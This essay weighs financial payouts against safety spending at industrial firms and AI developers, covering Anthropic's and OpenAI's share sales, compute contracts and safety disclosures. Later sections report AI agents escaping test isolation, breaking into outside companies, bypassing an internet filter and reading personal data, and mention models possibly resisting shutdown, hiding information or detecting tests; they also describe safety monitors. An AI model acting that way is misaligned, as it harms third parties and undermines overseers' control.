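Recent research on injuries has focused on who runs and monitors a company. Zhang (2025), in *Essays on Corporate Social Responsibility*, found more injuries at companies whose large shareholders were distracted, and fewer where the chief executive had broad experience or the top lawyer was a senior manager. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* links safety and labour violations to pay that gains value when the share price becomes more volatile. Boeing's executives, like many others, held stock options that reward this volatility, so the effects of executive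 pay and shareholder payouts on safety may be hard to separate.

The test looks feasible for injuries. Caskey and Ozel's database, which links each workplace to its parent company, is still available to researchers, and companies report payouts in their published accounts. A researcher could take the companies that just met their forecasts and compare injuries over the next two years between those that needed a buyback to do so and those that didn't. However, the records end in 2011 and would be of little use for studying explosions or crashes.

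### Injuries and disasters

Fires and explosions caused 0.23% of US workplace injuries in 2012, according to figures that Cohn and Wardlaw reproduce. Even a doubling of these injuries would have barely raised the total. The extra injuries at companies under financial pressure are probably mostly sprains, falls and cuts, which come from different failures than refinery explosions do.

Industries where the worst disasters can happen often have low injury rates. In Cohn and Wardlaw's sample, oil and gas workplaces had 2.4 injuries a year per 100 employees and chemical plants had 2.0, while makers of candy and soft drinks had 8.3. Injuries can also fall while a plant becomes more dangerous, as happened at BP's Texas City refinery. Cohn and Wardlaw's example of a company building a safety culture is Norfolk Southern, whose train derailed at East Palestine seven years after their paper appeared.

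All three large studies of listed companies also excluded regulated utilities, so they provide no direct evidence about PG&E. Rose's airline study is better evidence on disasters because it counted accidents, though it measured profits rather than payouts.

The two kinds of harm might still share a cause, since a manager who cuts training and upkeep to meet a target could make both falls and explosions more likely. But the injury studies cannot measure how much the risk of a disaster rises, and most samples include too few disasters to measure it either.

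### An invented example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an outsider follows 500 large industrial companies for ten years. Of these, 300 have high payouts. Five companies suffer a disaster, and four of the five have high payouts. The outsider then tries a narrower test, flagging only the 20 companies that have both high payouts and a documented backlog of safety work. Three of the disasters happen at these 20.

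| Companies flagged | Number | Disasters | Risk of disaster | False positives | Disasters missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies (the base rate) | 500 | 5 | 1.0% | 495 | 0 |
| High payouts | 300 | 4 | 1.3% | 296 | 1 |
| High payouts and a documented backlog | 20 | 3 | 15% | 17 | 2 |

The 300 companies with high payouts are more than twice as likely to have a disaster as the other 200, whose risk is 0.5%. But because most companies have high payouts, learning that a company does raises its estimated risk only from 1.0% to 1.3%. An outsider who avoided all 300 would wrongly avoid 296 that had no disaster.

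Even that small difference could be luck. If payouts had nothing to do with disasters, four or more of the five would still fall in the high-payout group about one time in three, because the group is so large. If one of the four disasters in that group had happened at a low-payout company instead, the group's risk would be 1.0%, the same as the base rate. A researcher would need about 2,000 companies in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a real difference between 1.3% and 0.5%.

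The narrower flag is more useful. Its 15% risk is 15 times the base rate, and three disasters among 20 companies would happen by chance only about once in a thousand tries. An outsider could also read the accident reports and repair records of 20 companies, but not of 300. Most of the flagged companies would still have no disaster, so the flag is a reason to look more closely but cannot prove neglect.

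The improvement may come mostly from the backlog, however. Suppose 12 companies with low payouts also have a documented backlog, and the fifth disaster happens at one of them. Flagging every company with a backlog would then pick out 32 companies and catch four of the five disasters, so 12.5% of the flagged companies would have a disaster. Requiring high payouts as well would raise that share to 15% but miss one more disaster. It would also exclude the Washington Metro, which had a published backlog but no shareholders to pay.

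## How money leaves AI companies that pay no dividends

Neither Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, nor OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, pays dividends, so a test based on dividends would not flag either company. In October 2026 Anthropic publicly filed a registration statement, which the SEC requires before a company first sells shares to the public. According to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing*, the company does not expect to pay a dividend "in the foreseeable future". New shareholders could not easily force one. The seven co-founders have 50.1% of the votes on most matters, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and as a public benefit corporation the company must weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of other people it affects.

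Both companies still pay out cash to buy employees' shares, cover tax on staff shares, pay fees to business partners and meet contracts for compute, the processing capacity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. Some of these payments work much like a buyback, and others are ordinary costs.

### Anthropic's losses and its cash

Anthropic's headline losses suggest it has no money to spare. The 2025 figures below come from Observer's *Dario Amodei’s $518 Billion Bet Gives AI’s Infrastructure Leaders the Upper Hand* (2026), and most of the 2026 figures come from Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*.

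| $ billion | 2025 | January to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 8.9 |
| Operating loss | 8 | 0.7 |
| Net loss | 42 | 80.7 |
| Accounting charges within the net loss | 34 | 72.4 |

Anthropic had raised money through convertible notes, which are debts that the lender can exchange for shares. The notes became more valuable as the company did, and Anthropic had to record the increase as a loss, although no cash left the business. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* is therefore wrong to attribute most of the 2026 loss to computing costs. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's cash flow for the half-year at positive $3.9 billion.

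At the end of June, Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, out of the $141.1 billion it had raised since its founding. In November it sold another $91.6 billion of shares to the public and $26 billion to seven technology companies, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic IPO proceeds hit $93.5 billion as underwriters exercise extra share option* (2026). Anthropic is not short of cash but, as with Boeing, that doesn't show whether its managers have refused any safety work.

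### Who buys the employees' shares

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, which are hard to sell while a company is private. Many therefore arrange tender offers, which are organised offers to buy shares from existing holders. If the invented pipeline company bought $1 million of shares from its staff, it would have $1 million less for inspections, but its bank balance would not change if a pension fund bought them instead.

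| Date | Sellers | Amount | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | OpenAI staff | About $1.5 billion | SoftBank |
| 2025 | Anthropic staff | Several hundred million dollars | Anthropic |
| October 2025 | OpenAI staff | $6.6 billion | Outside investors |
| February to April 2026 | Anthropic staff and executives | Up to $6 billion planned | Outside investors |
| August 2026 | OpenAI staff | About $7 billion | OpenAI |
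| November 2026 | Anthropic's co-founders | About $2 billion | Buyers in the public offering |

Anthropic's 2025 purchase of employee shares was effectively a buyback. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reports that Anthropic itself would pay, and that employees with at least two years' service could sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each. OpenAI's much larger sale that October cost the company nothing directly. Clark (2025), in *OpenAI staffers to sell $6 billion in stock to SoftBank, other investors*, named Thrive Capital, SoftBank and Dragoneer among the planned buyers. SoftBank had also been the buyer in 2024 (Fortune, 2024).

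In 2026 the two companies swapped methods. The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion* reports that outside investors would buy the shares. Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret* seems to describe the same sale, dating it to April and naming chief executive Dario Amodei and president Daniela Amodei among the sellers. The final amount is unclear.

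OpenAI, by contrast, used its own money in August to let employees cash out $7 billion of shares. Mint's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion ahead of potential IPO*, CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain* and Walter's *OpenAI-Aktie* (2026) all report this, but they rely on one Bloomberg story with unnamed sources. CNBC separately confirmed the sale, and OpenAI declined to comment. The evidence that the company paid is reasonably good, but there are no published accounts to check it against.

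The $7 billion was large for a company losing this much money. In the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, excluding $2.6 billion of staff pay in shares, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн*. Its revenue did not cover its costs, so in effect it bought the shares with investors' money. PG&E similarly issued new shares in the same year that it paid a dividend.

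OpenAI's managers had an alternative to having the company buy the shares in August, because outside investors had bought them in both earlier sales. The August purchase is therefore the closest thing to a discretionary payout at either company, but it is still weak evidence about priorities. Staff accept shares partly because they expect to be able to sell them, and a developer that never allowed sales might have to pay higher salaries or lose people, including safety researchers. The purchase also looks like a good deal for the remaining shareholders. OpenAI bought at a valuation of $852 billion and sold new shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion within a few months. At the later price, the shares it had bought would have been worth about $10 billion.

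The co-founders' sale at Anthropic's listing took no cash from the company. *Anthropic IPO raises $107.3 billion, surpassing SpaceX's record debut* (Mascarenhas and Lipschultz) reports that together they sold 23.6 million shares at $83, which comes to about $280 million each. Press estimates of $250 million or $260 million assumed a lower price. Anthropic also used no cash for its $2 billion match of shares that employees gave to charity, because it paid with about 28 million new shares.

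### Tax on the staff's shares

Anthropic also grants employees restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once certain conditions are met. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*, most of them require the employee to work for four years and the company's registration statement to take effect. The listing therefore released several years of shares at once, and the employees owed income tax on them.

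The company can handle this tax through net share settlement. Suppose an employee is due 100 shares worth $83 each and the tax rate is 40%. Anthropic keeps 40 shares, delivers 60 and sends the tax authorities $3,320 in cash. This leaves it in the same position as if it had delivered all 100 shares and bought 40 back.

Anthropic estimated in its final prospectus that these tax payments would come to about $4.3 billion, Libnanews reports. That is about 4% of the $104.8 billion that the company then expected to receive from the offering and the private placement, after costs, and about half of what it spent on compute in the first six months of the year. The prospectus lists operating costs, compute, hiring and possible acquisitions as uses for the rest of the proceeds, but gives no amount for any of them.

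Managers could have required employees to sell some shares on the market and pay the tax from the proceeds. That would have used none of the company's cash, but it would have added roughly 52 million shares to the 1.127 billion on sale in the offering. A company that wants to support its share price after listing has a reason to avoid those extra sales, and companies often buy back shares for the same reason.

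The reported cost of staff shares does not show the tax payment. Anthropic calculated that it would have recorded $2.9 billion of expense for these shares if it had listed on 30 June, but that expense depends largely on what the shares were worth when the company promised them, while the tax depends on their value when employees receive them. The $26.8 billion of future share expense in NDTV Profit's headline is also an accounting cost, and Anthropic will never pay most of it in cash.

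The listing triggered the $4.3 billion payment, so the payment is little evidence of managers' priorities in an ordinary year. Later payments will be more informative. If Anthropic keeps settling staff tax in cash every quarter while it cuts other budgets, it will be protecting those payments much as BP protected its dividend.

### Payments to partners

OpenAI pays Microsoft, its largest early backer, a share of its revenue that press reports put at 20%. Under terms the companies announced in April 2026, the payments continue through 2030 at the same percentage, up to a total cap. Earlier terms would have ended the payments once an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. If the 20% applies to all revenue, Microsoft's share of third-quarter revenue was about $2 billion.

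Microsoft is also a large shareholder in OpenAI, so the payment resembles a dividend to one shareholder. But managers don't decide each year whether to make it. A contractual payment reflects what the company was willing to give up when it negotiated, perhaps years earlier and when it had few other sources of money. A renegotiation is more useful to outsiders. In April OpenAI obtained a cap on its payments, which will leave it with more cash if revenue grows quickly, though the terms don't require it to spend that cash on safety.

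OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue, so if its sales dropped by a tenth, the payment would drop by a tenth too. OpenAI's other budgets would then have to absorb less of the loss than if it paid a fixed dividend.

Anthropic pays fees to the cloud companies that resell its models. Amazon, Google and Microsoft brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that Anthropic kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of serving customers, and 66 cents after also paying for partner fees and marketing. Anthropic therefore spent about $3.1 billion on partner fees and marketing in six months, though the accounts don't allow a clean split between the two.

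All three cloud companies are also Anthropic shareholders, so Anthropic's payments to them could be a fair price for a service or a payout under another name, like a water company's management fee to its parent. Nothing suggests that Anthropic overpays, but an outsider would need to know what other software companies pay to be sure. CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* reports that Anthropic warns investors that its partners' incentives "may not be fully aligned" with its own.

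### Adding up the compute contracts

Compute is by far the largest outflow. Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $450 billion to about $900 billion, mainly because they include different items.

| Total | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About $450 billion | Cloud agreements over the next seven to ten years, in a Wall Street Journal report |
| More than $450 billion | The part of all commitments that falls due by 2030 |
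| $518 billion | Deals with six partners in an earlier, confidential draft |
| $782 billion to $807 billion | Deals that Anthropic named in its October filing, as added up by Tom's Hardware |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's own total, which it published on 2 November |
| Another $150 billion to $175 billion | Arrangements without a fixed amount, which Anthropic leaves out of its total |

The two $450 billion figures match by coincidence. The Journal counted cloud agreements, apparently without the $161.2 billion of equipment that Anthropic leases through the chip company Broadcom. Business Today divided the full total by due date, with more than $70 billion due within 12 months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045.

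Tom's Hardware reached the $800 billion figure by adding unlike amounts: minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft, maximum payments to SpaceX, and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion for chips that suppliers would deliver from 2028. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* found that Anthropic had left its own table of obligations empty, including the total, through five confidential amendments and the first public filing. Anthropic completed the table 17 days before its shares began trading.

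Anthropic's own total is larger than the Tom's Hardware sum, even though it excludes deals with no fixed amount. Without those deals, the named contracts come to about $637 billion. The other $258 billion or so in Anthropic's total must come from contracts that it had not described individually, or had signed or enlarged since. Barron's gives a slightly higher total of $900.9 billion in Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*.

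The amount Anthropic must pay whatever happens matters more for a comparison with dividends. About 80% of the $518 billion in the earlier draft was fixed. The Amazon contract, for example, commits Anthropic to at least $110 billion by April 2036. If Anthropic uses less, it pays Amazon the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon seriously breaks the agreement and doesn't fix the problem. The SpaceX contract is worth up to $120.5 billion, but after early 2027 either side can end it with 90 days' notice.

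OpenAI has published no comparable list. It filed a confidential draft registration statement in June 2026 but does not plan to go public before 2027. Its best-known plan is Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre programme whose cost it expects to share with SoftBank, Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX. In November 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive, put OpenAI's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. The following February, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about $600 billion of compute spending by 2030. Outsiders cannot tell how much of either sum OpenAI is legally bound to pay.

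### Are the contracts a promised dividend?

Like a promised dividend, a fixed compute contract can leave less money for other budgets in a bad year, and it is harder to cancel. BP's board cancelled a dividend five days before it was due, but Anthropic's board could not cancel a compute payment to Amazon that way.

At the end of October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*. The company has $70 billion of commitments due over the next 12 months, so if revenue stayed at that level it would have $11 billion left for salaries, sales, safety staff and everything else. A 10% fall in revenue would leave about $3 billion. Anthropic's revenue has been growing very fast, so these figures illustrate the risk of a bad year more than the company's present position.

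Fixed contracts for compute may also make caution more expensive. A developer that holds back a finished model for another two months of testing still owes its suppliers for those months. Boeing similarly attached a cost to a safety decision when it promised Southwest a discount if the MAX needed simulator training, but a developer owes its compute bill whatever it decides about testing.

There are good arguments against comparing compute spending to dividends. A dividend buys the company nothing, whereas the company needs compute to train models and serve customers. Safety researchers also need it to test models for dangerous behaviour and study the models' inner workings. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two-thirds of it went to training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic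 does not disclose how it divides the pool, so outsiders cannot tell how much goes to safety.

A shared pool of compute also changes when safety research is likely to suffer. At the pipeline company, inspections are at risk in a bad year. An AI developer that loses customers in a bad year has idle chips that it must pay for anyway, so lending them to safety researchers costs almost nothing. Safety researchers are likely to run short of compute in good years, when every chip given to a safety experiment could be earning money. Anthropic says it has consistently had more demand than it could serve. Salaries, outside testers and the time to delay a release would still be at risk in a bad year, as the inspections were, because no contract already covers them.

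Anthropic also has ways to get through a bad year without cutting anything. It had $146.6 billion of cash, investments and unused bank credit at the end of September, before the share sale, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4B in data center commitments*. It can also pay Broadcom up to $42 billion of its lease payments in convertible notes instead of cash. If Anthropic misses agreed revenue targets, however, the interest rate on the notes rises from 9% to 13%, and Broadcom may convert them into shares at 85% of the market price. The notes are therefore most expensive when Anthropic is likely to need them.

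On balance, the contracts affect safety work that depends on people and time much as a promised dividend would. The comparison is much weaker for safety work that depends on chips. The contracts' total size is a poor signal for outsiders, because any developer that wants to compete at this level has to buy compute years ahead. Comparing the fixed payments due in the next year with the company's revenue and cash would be more useful. Free cash flow can understate the burden, because US accounting rules treat repayments on leases that resemble purchases as debt repayments, which reduce a company's cash but not its free cash flow.

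### Developers whose owners do pay out

Some large AI developers are, or belong to, companies that pay ordinary dividends and buy back shares. Meta and Microsoft develop their own models, and Alphabet owns Google DeepMind. The figures below are rounded and come from the companies' annual reports. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June.

| Company and year | Cash from operations ($ billion) | Capital spending ($ billion) | Buybacks ($ billion) | Dividends ($ billion) | Payout ratio |
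|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet 2024 | 125 | 53 | 62 | 7 | About 95% |
| Alphabet 2025 | 165 | 91 | 46 | 10 | About 75% |
| Meta 2024 | 91 | 37 | 30 | 5 | About 65% |
| Meta 2025 | 116 | 70 | 26 | 5 | About 70% |
| Microsoft 2024 | 119 | 44 | 17 | 22 | About 55% |
| Microsoft 2025 | 136 | 65 | 18 | 24 | About 60% |

Alphabet and Meta bought back less stock as their spending on data centres rose, and Meta bought back none in the last quarter of 2025. Microsoft's buybacks rose slightly but were well below the $33 billion of its 2022 financial year. None of the three companies cut its dividend. This pattern fits what executives told Brav and colleagues.

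Alphabet's lower payout ratio is not a sign of greater attention to safety, because the cash went into data centres and nothing in its accounts suggests that any of it went to safety work. Meta's ratio rose although it paid out less, because its free cash flow shrank faster. These companies also earn most of their money from advertising, software and cloud services, so a payout by the whole group is very weak evidence about the budget of one research team.

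When SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, filed to sell shares in May 2026, it disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, nearly $45 billion in all (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal*, 2026). Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. Outsiders thus learned about one of Anthropic's largest contracts from the company receiving the money, five months before Anthropic's own public filing. By the time Anthropic filed, the two companies had enlarged the deal to about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery.

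The private placement in November also brought in money from suppliers. Google and Nvidia each agreed to buy $10 billion of shares, and Microsoft, Broadcom and AMD bought some too. Google's purchase partly fulfilled an earlier promise to invest. Anthropic will pay these companies far more than they invested, but an outsider who counted only those payments would overstate the net outflow, as Alsup did with PG&E's dividends.

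### The routes compared

| Route | Who receives the money | The company's own cash? | Could managers choose otherwise? | Can outsiders see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff sell shares to outside investors | Staff and founders | No | Yes, but the company spends nothing | Mostly through press reports |
| Company buys staff shares | Current and former staff | Yes | Yes; outside investors could buy instead | Mostly through press reports while the company is private |
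| Net share settlement | Tax authorities, on behalf of staff | Yes | Yes; staff could sell shares to pay the tax | Yes, as an estimate in Anthropic's prospectus |
| Revenue share and resellers' fees | Microsoft and other cloud companies | Yes | Only when they negotiate the contract | Partly; the exact amounts are not public |
| Fixed compute contracts | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom and others | Yes, though notes can cover some Broadcom payments | Only before they sign | Yes at Anthropic since November 2026; only plans and press reports at OpenAI |
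| Cancellable compute contracts | SpaceX | Yes | Yes, with 90 days' notice after early 2027 | Yes, in both companies' filings |
| Dividends and buybacks by a developer's owner | Shareholders of Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft | Yes, the owner's | Yes | Yes, every quarter |

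## Whether deferred safety work at AI companies can be seen from outside

In the industrial cases, payouts meant little until someone could compare them with tasks left undone, such as work on the trees that PG&E's inspectors had marked. An outsider who has traced the cash leaving an AI developer also needs a record of safety work that someone requested but did not get.

Safety work at these companies includes testing new models for dangerous abilities, research on keeping AI under human control, securing the company's computers, and monitoring agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Compute, skilled staff and time before a release usually limit this work more than money does, and a shortage of them does not show up in the accounts. If a safety team asks for 1,000 chips and gets 400, another team uses the other 600 and the company's compute bill stays the same.

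### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment and promised it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then. The team's goal was to work out, within four years, how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the researcher Jan Leike led the team until both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI then dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute. The same month, *Fortune* cited about half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it had never received close to 20% and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

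If those accounts are right, this is as clear a deferral as BP's failure to provide the simulators its trainers asked for, because OpenAI had itself identified the work and quantified it. But most of the people who described the refusals were anonymous, and outsiders have no usage figures to check their accounts against.

The promise was also so vague that a shortfall was hard to measure. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and so had promised the team 20. If it meant to supply them evenly over four years, a team that had received about 4 units after ten months was on schedule. If it meant to supply them when the team needed them, 4 units might have been far too few. Refused requests suggest a shortfall either way, but only someone inside the company could have said how large it was.

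Before May 2024, OpenAI's promise would have misled outsiders. Anyone comparing AI developers in late 2023 would have considered OpenAI unusually committed to safety research, because it had published a number and most of its rivals had not.

### What OpenAI discloses now

A second 20% figure, easily confused with the first, appeared in August 2026 and refers to the compute overhead of OpenAI's safety monitoring. A month earlier, OpenAI agents undergoing a hacking test had escaped from their isolated system and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI responded with a new monitoring system. According to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI says it will not charge customers for the extra compute.

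The 20% is the extra computing that monitoring adds to the work OpenAI monitors, so if that work takes 100 hours of chip time, the monitoring takes about 20 more. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* points out that it is not a share of the company's chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that need little computing power scan a model's internal activity as it produces text and pass anything suspicious to more capable AI agents for investigation. OpenAI requires this for its strongest models during reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, and during tests in which the models can use software tools. Outsiders still don't know how much work the system covers.

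OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how its researchers use coding agents. The company has also promised regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its models, and has published an initial six. In November it said that the outside groups Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules for staff interviews, conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. But OpenAI does not appear to publish what share of its compute now goes to safety research, so outsiders still cannot compare that share with its 2023 promise.

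### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic gave no figure for safety research in the September draft of its registration statement, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It listed compute and infrastructure costs separately, but not safety costs. Press accounts of the public version in October mention no figure for safety spending either. They give a total staff of about 5,300 but not the number working on safety.

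Anthropic describes safety work as "resource-intensive" with unclear returns, and says it draws on the same limited funds as computing power and expensive staff, Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reports. Anthropic also tells investors that it needs a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive, which puts pressure on the time available for testing. This makes deferral plausible, but a general statement about limited resources does not show that managers postponed any particular work.

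Anthropic discloses much more about the dangers than SpaceX does. Risk factors took up about 80 of the 261 pages in the main text of Anthropic's draft, compared with 38 of 277 in SpaceX's filing. Anthropic warns that its models might try to resist shutdown or hide information. It also concedes that a model may know when it is being tested, which limits how well anyone can judge the model's safety.

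One number in Anthropic's public filing bears on deferral. The company estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. Anthropic keeps earning from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when enforcement is slow. But some of the violations may be purely commercial, and a month-long investigation has not necessarily been postponed.

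The best figure for safety spending comes from outside the filing. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI developers publish how they divide their compute. During one sample week, 13 to 20 July, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that the share was about 12% for the part of that research done mainly by AI.

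The 6% figure may underestimate safety's share of compute, because Anthropic counted compute that served safety and capability equally as capability work. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety research tends to need less compute than large training runs, so a low share does not by itself show neglect. The figure also comes from a single week chosen by the company, which is a small sample.

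If the July week was typical and research used two-thirds of compute, as Tom's Hardware estimated, safety work used roughly $360 million of compute in the first half of 2026. That is less than a tenth of what Anthropic expected to pay in tax on employees' shares at its listing. The estimate leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost.

Anthropic plans to keep publishing the share of its research compute that goes to safety, and changes in that share will be more informative than its level. However, the share can fall even as safety compute grows. If it fell from 6% to 4% while total research compute doubled, safety teams would have a third more compute than before.

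### Mowshowitz's reading

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in its filing. He complains that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and treats getting AI to behave as intended mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. In his view, Anthropic wants to claim a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

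The number of risk pages does not refute him, since most cover matters such as customers, copyright and competition. Companies also have reason to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over an omission. But that same risk of lawsuits weakens his criticism on costs. If Anthropic expected safety to cost it a great deal, its lawyers would have wanted investors to know, and the public filing does disclose suspended tests and a delayed model. His criticism is most convincing on spending, where investors have only general statements.

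Mowshowitz also identifies a conflict in Anthropic's business plan. The company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless it manages to use AI to build better AI, so chips lent to safety researchers compete with work it regards as essential to its survival. Anthropic would reply that the two goals go together, since it argues that making AI safer requires making it more powerful, a claim that The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* calls the filing's central paradox. If Anthropic is right, almost any training run could count as safety spending. Anthropic avoided this in its own count by classifying work that serves both purposes as capability work, but another developer could easily classify it as safety work.

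He finds little reassurance in the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake and can elect most of Anthropic's directors. He considers it good at corporate governance but poorly equipped to supervise AI safety, and notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

### The pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, sets out the safeguards the company will have in place as its models become more capable. Many people understood it as a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter post by itbb, reports a critic's claim that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. But the original text only implied a pause, and it allowed Anthropic to revise its commitments if other developers would not match them.

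Anthropic loosened its safety policy in stages. In October 2024 it replaced some numerical limits with qualitative ones, and SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut the company's score from 2.2 to 1.9. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Mowshowitz summarises the company's position as being that slowing down works only if the whole industry does it.

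Anthropic's change to its pledge was public two months before the first of its 2026 security incidents, early enough to count as an early signal. Outsiders could see from it that competition now counted for more in a decision to delay, but not whether any work had been left undone. The incidents came from a badly configured test system, which the old pledge would probably not have prevented. Anthropic also suspended some work that summer, even without the old pledge.

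### The pauses and transfers of 2026

In August Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers, roughly 3% of its staff, to security, reliability and privacy. The size of the move suggests managers thought those areas were understaffed. Managers may have been turning down staffing requests for months, or the company may have outgrown its systems, since its revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier. No public document shows which explanation is right, and reliability work serves customers as much as safety.

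The Anthropic incidents look even less like postponed spending, because checking whether a test machine can reach the internet costs almost nothing, much like fitting the bolts on Boeing's door plug. An outside company's test system allowed internet access although the instructions forbade it, and four Anthropic models entered real organisations' systems without permission during exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model gained administrator access and read someone's personal information. Anthropic blames the test system's configuration and says it found no sign that the models were deliberately evading oversight.

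At OpenAI, managers stopped reinforcement learning on the models closest to release for two weeks in August and kept the largest planned training run on hold for longer. Staff used the time to strengthen the company's research systems and to attack them to find weaknesses. As with Southwest's engine inspections, the speed of the response means the company could have done some of the work earlier. It is unknown whether anyone there had asked for it.

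The work done in August did not close every gap. Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter meant to block internet access and questioned an outside chatbot, and the company paused again. By the end of the month, OpenAI had held back a new model after poor safety test results, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

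### Could outsiders have known?

| Gap | When it existed | When outsiders learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little compute for OpenAI's Superalignment team | 2023 to 2024 | May 2024 | Departing staff and press reports |
| Internet access in Anthropic's hacking tests | From April 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Anthropic |
| Weak isolation of OpenAI's test agents | By 11 July 2026 | 16 to 21 July 2026 | Hugging Face, then OpenAI |
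| Possible shortage of security engineers at Anthropic | Unknown | August 2026 | The transfer itself |

In the two hacking cases, the companies did not know about the gaps either. Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming* describes intrusions into other companies that happened during internal tests and went unnoticed for months. Hugging Face announced its breach four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. If nobody inside a company has recorded a gap, outsiders have no record to find. Under a strict definition, such gaps are not deferred safety spending. They are closer to undetected faults such as PG&E's worn hook, which inspectors had climbed past.

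In September, Anthropic disclosed for the first time how much of its agents' activity it monitored. It said that an automatic monitor checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that in August the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and staff look at about 50 of the most serious. These figures would have been useful before July. They still omit the number of flagged cases waiting for review, which is the figure most like a maintenance backlog.

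Staff are another source of evidence. More than a thousand employees of AI companies signed a warning that AI development might outrun their ability to understand or control it. But they signed after the summer's break-ins, and the warning concerns the pace of the whole industry rather than a particular request that managers refused. In October the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, formally demanded information from Anthropic on subjects including safety and security. Investigators with legal powers obtained most of the internal evidence on Boeing and BP, so this demand may eventually reveal more than the company's own reports do.

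### Plentiful cash

There is a good case that Anthropic and OpenAI differ from Boeing, which paid out more than its profits while its managers refused cheap safeguards. Anthropic still held most of the money it had raised, and OpenAI had more than $73 billion in cash and securities, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1*.

OpenAI and Anthropic have also given up revenue out of caution. OpenAI withheld a finished model and is absorbing the cost of its monitoring. Anthropic delayed the initial training of an advanced model by more than a month to protect its technology from theft, although it tells investors that new models are essential to its growth.

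A company that spends heavily on buybacks and dividends could have paid for almost any safety project its staff proposed, so if managers postponed one, they did so by choice. The payouts make a deferral harder to excuse, but they are not evidence that one happened.

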